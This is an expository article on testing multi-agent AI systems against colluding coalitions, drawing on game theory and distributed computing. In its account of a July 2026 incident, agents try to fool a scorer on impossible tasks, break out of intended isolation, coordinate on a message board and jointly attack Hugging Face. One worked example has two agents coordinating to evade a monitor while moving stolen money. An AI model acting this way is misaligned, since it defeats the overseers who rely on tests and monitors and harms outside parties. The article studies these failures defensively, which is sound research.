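# Worst-case testing of multi-agent AI systems against colluding coalitions

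## Agents, coalitions and the difference between a test and a certificate

Worst-case testing of a multi-agent AI system is an attempt to find out how badly the system can fail when some of its agents act together against the others or against the purpose it was deployed for. The subject draws on game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by coordinating, and on distributed computing, where designers have to plan for faulty or hostile machines in a network. It now matters in practice because organisations are starting to replace single AI assistants with groups of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a human resources agent that processes new staff and has to coordinate with other agents that set up computer access and payroll.

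An agent is an AI system that observes and acts in an environment, often in pursuit of a goal. Its policy is the rule, possibly with some randomness, that determines its next action from what it has observed. If the agent runs on a large language model, the policy results from the model's weights, the prompt, the tools and the stored memory. Nobody can write such a policy down as a short formula, so a tester learns about it mostly by running the agent. A joint action is the list of all the agents' actions at a given moment, and the system objective is the quantity the deployer wants the whole group to achieve.

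A coalition is a subset of the agents that choose their behaviour together. A joint deviation is a coordinated change of behaviour by all members of a coalition while the other agents keep their policies. An agent outside the coalition may keep its policy and still act differently because of messages it reads from the coalition, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

### Seven reviewers and a payment

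Suppose a company has seven agents review every outgoing payment. Each must vote to approve or reject, and the payment goes out if at least four approve. The system objective is to pay legitimate invoices and stop fraudulent ones. Up to *k* of the seven agents may collude to get a fraudulent invoice paid.

A tester who examines the reviewers one at a time might place one corrupted reviewer among six sound ones and check whether a bad payment goes through. If the six reliably reject fraud, it never does. Two or three corrupted reviewers also achieve nothing, but four of the seven control the outcome, and repeating the single-agent test would never reveal this. Questioning each reviewer alone on sample invoices may also fail, because an agent might approve fraud only after another reviewer uses an agreed phrase, which it won't see when tested alone.

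When honest reviewers can make mistakes, the probability that a fraudulent invoice passes rises gradually with the number of colluders. Suppose each honest reviewer wrongly approves a fraudulent invoice one time in ten, independently of the others, and colluders always approve. With *k* colluders, the invoice passes if at least 4 − *k* of the 7 − *k* honest reviewers make a mistake. With three colluders, one mistake among the four honest reviewers is enough, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

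| Colluders | Mistakes needed among the honest | Chance that the fraud passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 34% |
| 4 | none | 100% |

Real models show a comparable gap between how they behave alone and in combination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues in which single models produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them, each given the part of the task it would do, succeeded 43% of the time. A human adversary would divide the task, so the result concerns combination more than collusion. It still shows that the safety of each model when tested alone is poor evidence that the combination is safe.

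### Where collusion belongs among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether cooperation is desirable and how closely the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to work together, as when two vehicles yield to opposite sides of the road. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is undesirable cooperation. The classification also includes seven risk factors that can cause these failures, among them the effects of network structure, goals or capabilities that emerge at the group level, and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents.

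The case of the seven reviewers belongs under collusion, even though they all work for the same company, because seven votes are worth more than one only if nobody arranges them. Many AI safety proposals also depend on the absence of collusion. When one AI system oversees another, or attacks it to expose its faults, the check fails if the two collude.

Collusion ordinarily implies secrecy, and usually a broken rule. Hammond and colleagues use a looser definition for AI systems, because it may be hard to ascribe intention to a simple algorithm and because agents may coordinate without anything a person would recognise as a conversation. Their real-world example is German petrol retailing, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms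 had arrived at collusive pricing. Worst-case testing defines a coalition even more loosely. It requires neither secrecy nor intent, and the tester counts any joint behaviour the members can produce.

As of February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of leading models that went beyond individual systems. Researchers have since begun to audit cooperating groups for collusion, as in *Colosseum* (2026).

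### Average behaviour, attack search and proof

A company that asks whether its seven reviewers are safe could mean several things. It could be asking how the group behaves on average, which it can measure by running the system on a sample of ordinary payments and counting the errors. This helps with budgeting but is nearly useless for detecting collusion. If three reviewers collude only on invoices from one supplier, and those invoices make up one in ten thousand payments, a random sample of a thousand payments has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

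The worst case could instead mean the worst behaviour that a determined tester can find. An attack search tries different members, instructions and ways of signalling to find a coalition and a joint deviation that succeed. Or the company could want to know what a proof can rule out. A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that no coalition within a stated limit can cause a stated failure.

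An attack search gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk, while a certificate gives an upper bound. Let *w* be the highest probability with which three colluders can get a fraudulent invoice paid, over every choice of the three and everything they might do. If a search finds a coalition that succeeds in 34% of cases, then *w* is at least 34%, give or take sampling error, and a better search may raise that figure. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that *w* is low, because the tester may have been a weak attacker. A certificate proves that *w* is at most some value, but that value may be too high to be useful, and a bound of 100% is true of any system.

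In the simple voting model, the two bounds are equal. An extra approval can never turn an approved payment into a rejected one, so three colluders can do no better than approve every time. That strategy succeeds with probability 34%, so *w* is exactly 34%. But this argument holds only if honest reviewers err independently and the colluders cannot influence their votes. Suppose the company lets reviewers read one another's comments before voting. The three colluders can then write persuasive comments, which may raise an honest reviewer's error rate from one in ten to one in three, and an attack search could well find a success rate far above 34%. The theorem would still hold for the original model, but that model would no longer describe the system that handles the payments.

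A lower bound is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but a deployer who wants assurance needs an upper bound and some reason to believe its assumptions.

### Shared weights and shared messages

The independence assumption deserves the most suspicion. In the example with no colluders, the vote reduces the error rate from 10% for one reviewer to 0.27% for the group only because the reviewers' errors are independent. If the seven reviewers are copies of one model with the same prompt, and the same invoices mislead all of them, the group approves fraud 10% of the time, about 37 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. The group is then no more accurate than a single reviewer, even though its unanimous votes look reassuring.

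Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents are built on the same base model, which consistently misreads a certain linguistic pattern. When fraudsters adopt the pattern, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Buying from several suppliers only partly helps, because different base models still tend to have similar architectures and training methods and overlapping training data. Hammond and colleagues add an economic reason to expect the problem to persist: the cost of building leading models keeps their number small.

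Communication is a separate source of dependence. Language models tend to agree with what others have told them, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents may reinforce an error that none of them held with much confidence at first. Even without discussion, a vote can produce the same pressure if the agents see each other's votes. Agents can also coordinate without communicating. Hammond and colleagues point out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause, and they discuss how an agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so it may as well choose what is best for both. Two copies of a model could reach the same plan this way.

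None of these mechanisms requires a conspiracy, but they all affect the choice of *k*. Anyone relying on a certificate against three colluders out of seven needs some reason to believe that a fourth would not join them. There may be one if the seven are people from different departments, but if they are copies of one model, whatever leads one to approve a fraudulent invoice may lead them all to do so. The prudent value of *k* may then be seven, in which case a majority vote offers no protection.

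### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents formed a coalition that nobody had designed. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the agents involved had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. While doing so, some found traces of the others, and on the evening of July 8 one agent set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and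 files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Agents joined the attack quickly. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. The agents also divided the labour. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and METR found that 9 agents in a random sample of 30 had received work traceable to that agent. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal research model.

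It is unclear how far this generalises. METR had to leave much of the reading of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents whose judgement it considered unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the activity. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which may explain some of their readiness to take instructions, but METR did not have the scope to investigate this. The models were also operating under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production system-level guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

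The incident is therefore better read as a lower bound on what such coalitions can do, and it gives no estimate of how often they form in ordinary use. Although nobody was searching for a coalition, agents drawn almost entirely from one model assembled a working one of several hundred within days, across a separation their operator believed was in place. A certificate that assumed the agents could not communicate would have become invalid on the first evening.

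METR also found agents that agreed to experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Some had little budget left, and agents acting as recruiters pressed them to take part. An analysis limited to coalitions in which every member stands to gain would not cover this behaviour. This is one reason the formal criteria treat members who seek a gain separately from members who may do anything.

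## What it means for a system to withstand a coalition

Game theorists usually assume that agents abandon their assigned behaviour only when they gain by it, while designers of fault-tolerant networks assume that some machines may do anything. Each assumption leads to its own definitions of withstanding a coalition, but one quantity is enough to state most of them.

Let *n* agents follow a joint policy σ, which is the list of all their policies, and let uᵢ(σ) be the expected payoff of agent i. For a pricing algorithm the payoff might be profit. For a language-model agent it is usually a score that the tester has chosen. Suppose the members of a coalition C switch to a joint deviation τ. The payoff of agent i, which may be inside or outside C, then changes by

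gᵢ(C, τ) = uᵢ(C plays τ, the rest play σ) − uᵢ(all play σ).

### When members deviate only to gain

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its policy alone:

gᵢ({i}, τ) ≤ 0 for every agent i and every deviation τ.

A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can raise its own payoff by deviating alone. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* uses a game to show how little this implies about groups. Each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, everyone gets nothing. All picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. But two players who switch together double their payoffs, and a tester who tried the agents one at a time would miss this.

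Robert Aumann proposed a stricter criterion in 1959, the strong Nash equilibrium, which covers coalitions of every size up to the whole group. As Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) restate it in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, no coalition may have a joint deviation that makes all its members strictly better off:

for every coalition C and every τ, gᵢ(C, τ) ≤ 0 for at least one member i of C.

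The payoffs of outsiders don't count, and a single member who fails to gain is enough to rule a deviation out.

Some games have no strong Nash equilibrium. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues use, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a player does better by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But if both switch to cooperating, each gains 0.4, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show that it still has none if the players can correlate their choices, for instance by following a shared coin flip.

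In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston responded to this difficulty with coalition-proof equilibrium, which applies Aumann's inequality only to self-enforcing deviations, meaning those the members would stick to. A deviation by C is self-enforcing if it is itself a coalition-proof equilibrium of the smaller game that the members of C play among themselves while everyone else's policy stays fixed. The definition is recursive and starts from single agents, for whom coalition-proofness requires only a best response. Mutual defection is coalition-proof because each player could gain another 0.4 by breaking an agreement to cooperate, so that agreement isn't self-enforcing.

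Dismissing a coalition's deviation because some members would gain by breaking the agreement is reasonable for people who cannot hold one another to it. It is much less reasonable for AI agents under one attacker's control, or for copies of a model that reliably carry out a shared plan, because they need no incentive to keep to the agreement. A tester who dismissed every such deviation could miss attacks that these agents can carry out.

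Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, went in the opposite direction and made the criterion stricter than Aumann's, except that they limited the size of the coalition. A joint policy is k-resilient if

gᵢ(C, τ) ≤ 0 for every member i of every coalition C of at most k agents, and every τ.

Abraham and colleagues count a coalition's deviation as a failure if it benefits a single member, even if all the other members lose. They chose this definition because one player may control the rest of the coalition, for example by hijacking several nodes of a network, or may threaten or pay the others.

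The seven payment reviewers illustrate the difference between a strong Nash equilibrium and resilience. Suppose honest reviewers never make mistakes, each reviewer loses 2 points for approving a fraudulent invoice, and one corrupt reviewer also receives a share worth 5 points if the invoice is paid. If that reviewer and three others form a coalition, they can get the invoice paid, which gains the corrupt reviewer 3 points and loses the other three 2 points each. This deviation is compatible with a strong Nash equilibrium, but it means the group is not 4-resilient. An attacker who controls all four agents will not care about the three losses.

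Abraham and colleagues defend the size limit by arguing that large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate. That was plausible for the systems of 2006, but the size of the coalition that attacked Hugging Face makes it a poor default assumption for copies of one model that can exchange messages.

Readers have to check which definition of *k*-resilience a result uses. In a 2011 review with the same main title, Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern call a policy *k*-resilient if the members of a coalition cannot *all* gain, which is Aumann's condition with a limit on coalition size. Under that definition, the corrupt reviewer and its three victims would not count against a policy's resilience. With *k* = 1, both definitions reduce to Nash equilibrium.

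### When some agents may do anything

Even the stricter version of resilience can hold in a very fragile system. In a bargaining game that Halpern describes, each of *n* agents gets 2 if all of them stay at the table. An agent that leaves gets 1, and if anyone leaves, those who stayed get 0. When everyone stays, all have the highest payoff the game offers, so no coalition can gain and the arrangement is k-resilient for every *k*. Yet if one of seven agents leaves, the total payoff falls from 14 to 1. The agent that leaves also loses, so it has no incentive to go, but a software fault or a misread instruction could make it leave anyway.

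The criterion that catches this case is immunity. A joint policy is t-immune if

gᵢ(T, τ) ≥ 0 for every agent i outside T, every set T of at most t agents, and every τ.

Only the payoffs of agents outside T count here. The members of T may do anything, even if it lowers their own payoffs, so they are what distributed computing calls Byzantine agents. Staying at the table is not even 1-immune, because a single agent can lower the others' payoffs by deviating.

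A real system may contain colluders who want to gain as well as agents that behave arbitrarily. Abraham and colleagues therefore combine the two criteria. A joint policy is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and if, for all disjoint sets C and T of at most *k* and *t* agents,

uᵢ(T plays τ, the rest play σ) ≥ uᵢ(T plays τ, C plays φ, the rest play σ)

for every member i of C and all joint deviations τ and φ. Whatever the Byzantine agents do, no member of C can gain from the coalition's deviation. (The inequality that Abraham and colleagues print constrains only the payoffs of C, so immunity has to stand as a separate condition.)

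A system can be resilient and immune without being robust, because Byzantine agents may happen to help the colluders. Suppose that every reviewer who approves a fraudulent invoice gets a share of the money if it is paid, and that those who rejected it lose points. A policy of rejecting all fraud is 3-resilient, since three approvals earn nothing, and 3-immune, since three saboteurs cannot change the result. But it is not (3,1)-robust, because if one Byzantine reviewer approves, three colluders can supply the remaining votes and collect the money. Colluders and saboteurs count toward the same limit, so the policy is (k,t)-robust only if *k* + *t* is at most 3. A company that tested for each threat separately would overestimate how many colluders and saboteurs its vote can withstand together.

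### Why exact criteria often fail

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. This guarantee fails if two or more agents can deviate together. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has no equilibrium that withstands both individual and joint deviations. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to agents belonging to several possible coalitions, so that a policy that removes one coalition's reason to deviate may create a reason for another. Coalition-proof equilibrium is a weaker criterion that more games satisfy, but some three-player games have no such equilibrium.

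Robustness can also be impossible simply because messages have a cost. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern consider a protocol that achieves something useful, requires communication and charges agents a small cost per message. Suppose agent i sends the first message, to agent j. If j is Byzantine and never communicates with anyone, i can skip the message, save its cost and lose nothing. Because i gains by deviating against this one possible behaviour of j, the protocol is not (1,1)-robust, however many agents the system has. Messages between language-model agents also cost money and take computing time, so the same argument applies if the agents' payoffs include those costs.

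A policy that meets the criteria may still be a bad one. In the bargaining game, an agent that goes home gets 1 regardless of what the others do. An arrangement in which everyone goes home is therefore immune to any number of Byzantine agents, and no coalition smaller than the whole group can gain by staying. But it is worth only half as much as the fragile arrangement in which everyone stays. In the messaging example, the criteria are trivially met if nobody sends anything. A deployer who selected a policy for robustness alone could end up with agents that do nothing.

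Designers can relax the requirement in two ways. They can narrow the range of Byzantine behaviour against which the colluders' incentives must hold. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern describe systems in which each gain-seeking agent prepares for the Byzantine behaviour that would hurt it most. This is achievable in practice, but the agent's policy may be far from its best response if the Byzantine agents do something else. Designers can also tolerate small gains from deviation. In a live-streaming system that the same paper cites, a participant can improve its payoff by at most 10% by deviating alone, and tolerating this gain lets the system handle participants who join and leave.

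### Measuring how much a coalition can gain

Liu and colleagues follow the second route and turn the tolerance into a measurement. Let π be a joint strategy, meaning a probability distribution over joint actions, so that agents may correlate what they do. Let S be the collection of coalitions that the tester wants to consider, such as all those with up to three members. The coalition exploitability of π is

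E(π) is the maximum of (1/|C|) × Σ gᵢ(C, b) over every coalition C in S and every joint action b of its members, where the sum is over the members i of C.

The gains in this formula are expected values when the outsiders' actions come from π. Adding up the members' gains assumes that they can share the proceeds, and dividing by the number of members allows comparison between coalitions of different sizes. A minimum average-strong equilibrium is a joint strategy with the lowest possible coalition exploitability. One always exists, because the formula defines a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of strategies, but finding one can require a great deal of computation.

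The prisoner's dilemma has three coalitions to check: each player alone and the pair. A player deviating alone always gains most by defecting, while the pair always gains most if both cooperate. Liu and colleagues give the payoffs and the solution, which is a coin flip between the two outcomes in which exactly one player defects. The gains below are calculated from the formula.

| Joint strategy | Payoff per player | Best gain for one player | Best average gain for the pair | Coalition exploitability |
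|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Even mixture of those two outcomes | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Each player flips its own coin | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| One shared coin decides who defects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, each player expects 0.5, getting 1 half the time and 0 half the time. A player that switches to always defecting meets a cooperator half the time and a defector half the time, so it expects (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, a gain of 0.1. If both players switch to cooperation, each gets 0.6, also a gain of 0.1.

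No joint strategy does better. Under any joint strategy, the average of the two players' gains from always defecting, plus the pair's average gain from always cooperating, is at least 0.2. This is because each outcome adds its probability multiplied by 0.4 if both players act alike, or by 0.2 if exactly one defects. At least one of the two averages must therefore be at least 0.1.

Replacing mutual defection with the shared coin gives a single player a reason to deviate, but it reduces a coalition's possible gain from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the total payoff from 0.4 to 1. Most designers would accept that tradeoff. The comparison also shows that a group can be a Nash equilibrium, and so pass every test of its individual members, even when a different arrangement would withstand coalitions much better.

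Larger groups seem to make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues ran standard learning algorithms, in which players adjust their choices to past results, on random games of increasing size. Coalition exploitability rose with the size of the game, even though they counted only coalitions of one or two players. In a separate set of random games, some strategies were stable against any one player deviating alone and had coalition exploitability close to the minimum, but the learning algorithms did not find them. These are abstract games with random payoffs and may not resemble deployed systems, but the results are a reason not to assume that agents trained separately will settle on an arrangement that resists coalitions.

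The average can also conceal a serious failure. The corrupt reviewer and its three accomplices have an average gain of (3 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4, or −0.75. No other coalition in that example can achieve a positive average either, so coalition exploitability is zero even though one member profits from fraud. Liu and colleagues consider a variant that uses the largest gain of any member instead of the average. If agents choose their actions independently and the tester allows every coalition of up to *k* members, a value of zero in this variant is equivalent to k-resilience in the stricter sense. A tester who suspects that one agent controls the others should prefer this variant.

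Both variants also assume that the coalition commits to its joint action before it learns what π has told its members to do. Real agents can decide after reading their instructions, which in some games lets them gain more than the formula indicates.

### Gain against damage

The bargaining game has a coalition exploitability of zero, the best value that a fixed arrangement can have, and a single agent can destroy almost all of its value. No refinement of the average will fix this, since the saboteur accepts a loss. The tester has to measure something else. If V is the system objective, the worst damage that *k* agents can cause is

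Let V be the system's performance when its agents play given strategies, and let σ be the strategy they are meant to play. D(k) is the most that any coalition of at most k agents can lower V by playing some joint strategy τ while the other agents keep playing σ. Formally, D(k) is the maximum, over every such coalition C and every τ, of V(all play σ) − V(C plays τ, the rest play σ).

With seven bargaining agents and V equal to their total payoff, D(1) is 13 out of 14. *Colosseum* also starts from the group's objective and measures collusion as regret.

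A coalition can also gain without harming any other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain 0.4 by moving from mutual defection to cooperation, and whether anyone should object depends on how this affects people outside the game. Two warehouse robots that learn to share a charging station will please their deployer, but two petrol stations that cooperate by keeping prices high gain at their customers' expense. Coalition exploitability is 0.4 in both cases because it measures only the coalition's gain.

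Immunity measures harm, but only to other agents in the game. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes the collusion in the Hugging Face incident as leaving no agent worse off. That is probably too strong, since some agents put their own tasks at risk to help the others. But the paper is still right on its main point, that the principal victim was an outside company whose losses appear in no agent's payoff. A tester can account for those losses by adding the company to the model as a player with no moves, or by including them in V.

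Rose and colleagues also doubt that language models have coherent utilities. If they are right, a gain-based test of such agents measures gains in a score the tester made up, and the agents may pursue something quite different. The damage D(k) does not depend on what the agents want, but it is too pessimistic. Four of seven reviewers can always defeat a majority vote, so D(4) takes its maximum value for every such system, even one whose reviewers belong to rival companies and have strong reasons to expose one another.

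### Collusion as gain at someone's expense

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by both the colluders' gain and the victims' loss. The definition applies to partially observable stochastic games, in which agents act repeatedly and see only part of the situation. In the restatement by Rose and colleagues, there is a set C of at least two colluders and a separate, non-empty set of victims. A joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if every colluder gets strictly more under π′ than under π and every victim gets strictly less. It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, so that no agent has a reason to abandon either on its own.

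If customers count as a third player, the two petrol stations that move from low to high prices are weakly collusive. In a single round they are not strongly collusive, because each could gain by undercutting the other. The charging robots are not collusive, because they have no victim. Two agents that leave the bargaining table together are not collusive either, because both lose. This definition fits the ordinary meaning of "collusive" better than coalition exploitability does, but a test based on it alone would miss sabotage.

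Foxabbott and colleagues leave secrecy and intention out of their definition of collusion, on the grounds that open or unintended collusion does the same harm and that artificial systems may not have intentions. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) keeps secrecy in its definition, under which colluders covertly break the designer's rules, subvert the system's goals and benefit at others' expense. Worst-case testing needs the broader definition, which also covers open and unintended collusion.

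Rose and colleagues define collusion without payoffs. The platform's operator decides which actions are harmful, and a group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all take such an action. They wanted to require that the communication caused the action, but checking this means rerunning the system without the messages, which is not always possible, so they require only correlation. This makes the definition practical for monitoring, but it can count agents as colluding when they talked about routine work and took harmful actions independently. It also excludes copies of one model that arrive at the same harmful plan without communicating.

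The choice between these criteria depends mainly on who controls the agents. In a marketplace where competing firms run their own agents, a member that loses will probably leave the coalition, so coalition exploitability is a useful estimate of how tempting a cartel is. The definition by Foxabbott and colleagues then separates harmful cartels from harmless cooperation. If one firm might control several agents, or pay others for their help, the stricter form of k-resilience is the better choice. For an open network with both self-interested participants and faulty or hostile ones, the right criterion is (k,t)-robustness, or an approximation to it if sending messages uses up resources.

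If a company runs all the agents itself, however, its seven payment reviewers have no profits of their own. The likely threats are a hijacked agent, a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice, or a flaw that all copies of the model share. None of these depends on what the reviewers would gain, so the company should set a limit on D(k), where *k* is the number of reviewers that a single cause could corrupt.

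## Finding the most damaging joint behaviour of a given coalition

To work out D(k), a tester has to know how much damage each coalition can do. A coalition's best joint attack is the joint deviation that does the most damage, or gains the coalition the most, while all the other agents keep their policies. How hard this attack is to find depends heavily on whether the members can tell one another what they see.

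### Members who share everything they observe

If the coalition's members can share all their observations instantly and privately, the tester can replace them with one imaginary controller that receives every member's observations and chooses every member's action. The other agents may still react to the coalition's messages, but their policies are fixed, so they react with fixed probabilities and the controller can treat them as part of the environment.

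Let s be the state, meaning everything that affects what happens next, including the other agents' memories. Let *a* be a joint action of the members, d(s, a) the damage it does immediately, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next state is s′. The most further damage that the coalition can do from s is then

W(s) = max over *a* of [d(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′)], where the sum is over the possible next states s′.

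This problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent that plans ahead. The tester solves it by working backwards from the last step. If the controller cannot see the whole state s, the tester replaces s with the controller's record of everything the members have observed.

If three of the seven payment reviewers collude and can comment before the vote, their best final step is to vote to approve the fraudulent payment. One step earlier, they choose whether to comment. If they stay silent, the fraud passes 34% of the time, as in the simple voting model. If their comments raise the honest reviewers' error rate to one in three, it passes 80% of the time. Commenting might also alert the company, which would then stop the payment, but it is still the better choice for the colluders unless that risk exceeds 57%.

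The equation covers a large number of options. If each of *k* members has *m* actions, there are mᵏ joint actions at every step. Three colluders who can only vote for one of two options have 2³, or 8, joint actions. If each also attaches one of 50 prepared comments to the vote, each has 100 actions and together they have 100³, or a million. If each may instead write any 20 tokens (the units of text that a language model produces) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are roughly 10²⁸² possible sets of comments. For language-model agents, the equation therefore mainly defines what an attack search is meant to approximate.

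### Members with private information

Suppose instead that the members can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once play begins. Every day, two colluding agents each move stolen money to account X or account Y. A monitor reads each agent's log with probability one half, independently of whether it reads the other's. Each agent knows whether its own log is being read, but not whether the other agent's is. To escape detection, the agents must choose different accounts on days when the monitor reads both logs and the same account on all other days.

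The agents would always escape if they could share what they know, but without communication they can escape at most 75% of the time. Each agent's plan consists of two choices, one for when the monitor reads its log and one for when it doesn't. For the accounts to match on all days when the monitor reads at most one log, all four choices must be the same. But then the accounts also match on days when the monitor reads both logs, and the agents get caught.

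A controller could decide what to do on each kind of day separately. The two agents can't, because each choice applies to two kinds of day and the best choice depends on what the other agent chooses. Here a tester can try all 16 combinations of plans, but if each agent had 20 private situations to plan for, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

In an adversarial team game, a team of players with the same payoff faces an opponent who loses what they gain. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, proved that if the team members can communicate freely during play, an algorithm can find their optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. If they can't, even finding their best reply to an opponent whose strategy is fixed and known is NP-hard, which means that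 no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, credit a 2001 paper by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern with showing that team coordination is NP-hard even when the members can correlate their strategies in advance.

The proof by Celli and Gatti uses MAX-SAT, the puzzle of choosing truth values for variables to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a list. A typical condition is "x is true or y is false". In the version for two colluders, the first colluder sees a randomly chosen condition and names one variable in it. The second colluder hears only the variable and says whether it is true or false. They win if that answer satisfies the condition. The second colluder's plan must include an answer for every variable, so it is a choice of truth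 values for the puzzle. The pair's best chance of winning therefore equals the largest fraction of conditions that any one choice of truth values can satisfy.

Approximating the coalition's best joint behaviour is also hard. Celli and Gatti show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than (7/8)ʰ of the best achievable payoff in games 3h moves deep. This limit is 51% at 15 moves and 26% at 30. It applies to the worst case, however, and in random three-player games their exact method for finding the coalition's best reply was very fast on every instance they tried.

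Extra communication cannot hurt a coalition that is free to ignore it, so the damage its members could do with full sharing is an upper bound on the damage they can do without it. In the example of the two accounts, this bound is 100%, while the true value is 75%. The bound is often much easier to compute than the exact answer, and it is a certificate for that coalition as long as the model describes the system correctly. Full sharing is also the more realistic assumption for agents that can open their own message board, as those in the Hugging Face incident did.

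### Coordination against an opponent that adapts

If the other agents' policies are fixed, a coalition gains nothing by randomising over plans, because at least one plan in the mixture does at least as much damage as the mixture itself. Randomising helps if an opponent can adapt, for instance when the company retunes its monitor after every incident.

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium in 1997 for teams whose members randomise independently. The members choose the probabilities that guarantee the team the highest expected payoff against an opponent who may know those probabilities. If the members can also draw a joint plan at random before play, they can usually do better. Their best strategy is then called a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device, and the device could be as simple as a coin that only the members see.

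*Ex ante coordination in team games*, by Farina, Celli and colleagues, gives a small example. Two team members and an opponent each choose one of two sides without seeing the others' choices. The team scores 2 if both members match the opponent and 0 otherwise. If the members toss one coin beforehand and both follow it, they match the opponent half the time and average 1, whatever the opponent does. If each tosses a separate coin, they both match only a quarter of the time and average 0.5, which is the most that independent randomisation can guarantee.

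Communication during play can help a team much more than coordination in advance. Celli and Gatti describe a game in which the opponent picks an action, a spy on the team sees it, and the other team members must all pick that same action to win. With ten actions and two members besides the spy, the team wins every time if the spy can talk. The team can guarantee only a 10% chance of winning if its members can coordinate only in advance, and 1% if they can't coordinate at all. Such extremes seem to be uncommon. In random three-player games with about 2,000 possible endings, communication during play increased the team's payoff by less than a factor of two on average, compared with a theoretical worst case of more than 45.

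A deployer can also use the value of the coordinated game to judge how much a better defence could achieve. If the outsiders act as a single defender that forgets nothing, this value is the lowest expected payoff to which any policy can hold a coalition that studies the policy before choosing its attack. If the best joint attack against the current defence earns well above this value, a better defence exists. The calculation becomes harder still when the defenders are also a team with private information. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), in *Team Belief DAG*, prove that this problem belongs to a complexity class that computer scientists believe to be strictly harder than that of the single-defender problem.

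### Planning from what all members know

Zhang and colleagues make the planning problem smaller with a structure they call the team belief DAG, a graph without cycles. It relies on an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the members know in common. Because the coordinator doesn't know a member's private situation, it issues a prescription, which lists an action for every private situation the member might be in.

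The coordinator for the two agents with the stolen money starts with four possible kinds of day and chooses from 16 prescriptions. In a longer game, each node of the graph is a set of situations that the members cannot jointly rule out. After every prescription, whatever the members all observe narrows the set. Different courses of play that lead to the same set share a node, so the algorithm has to work out only once what the team should do from there. The coordinator always knows which node it has reached, so a problem with private information becomes one without it, though usually a larger one.

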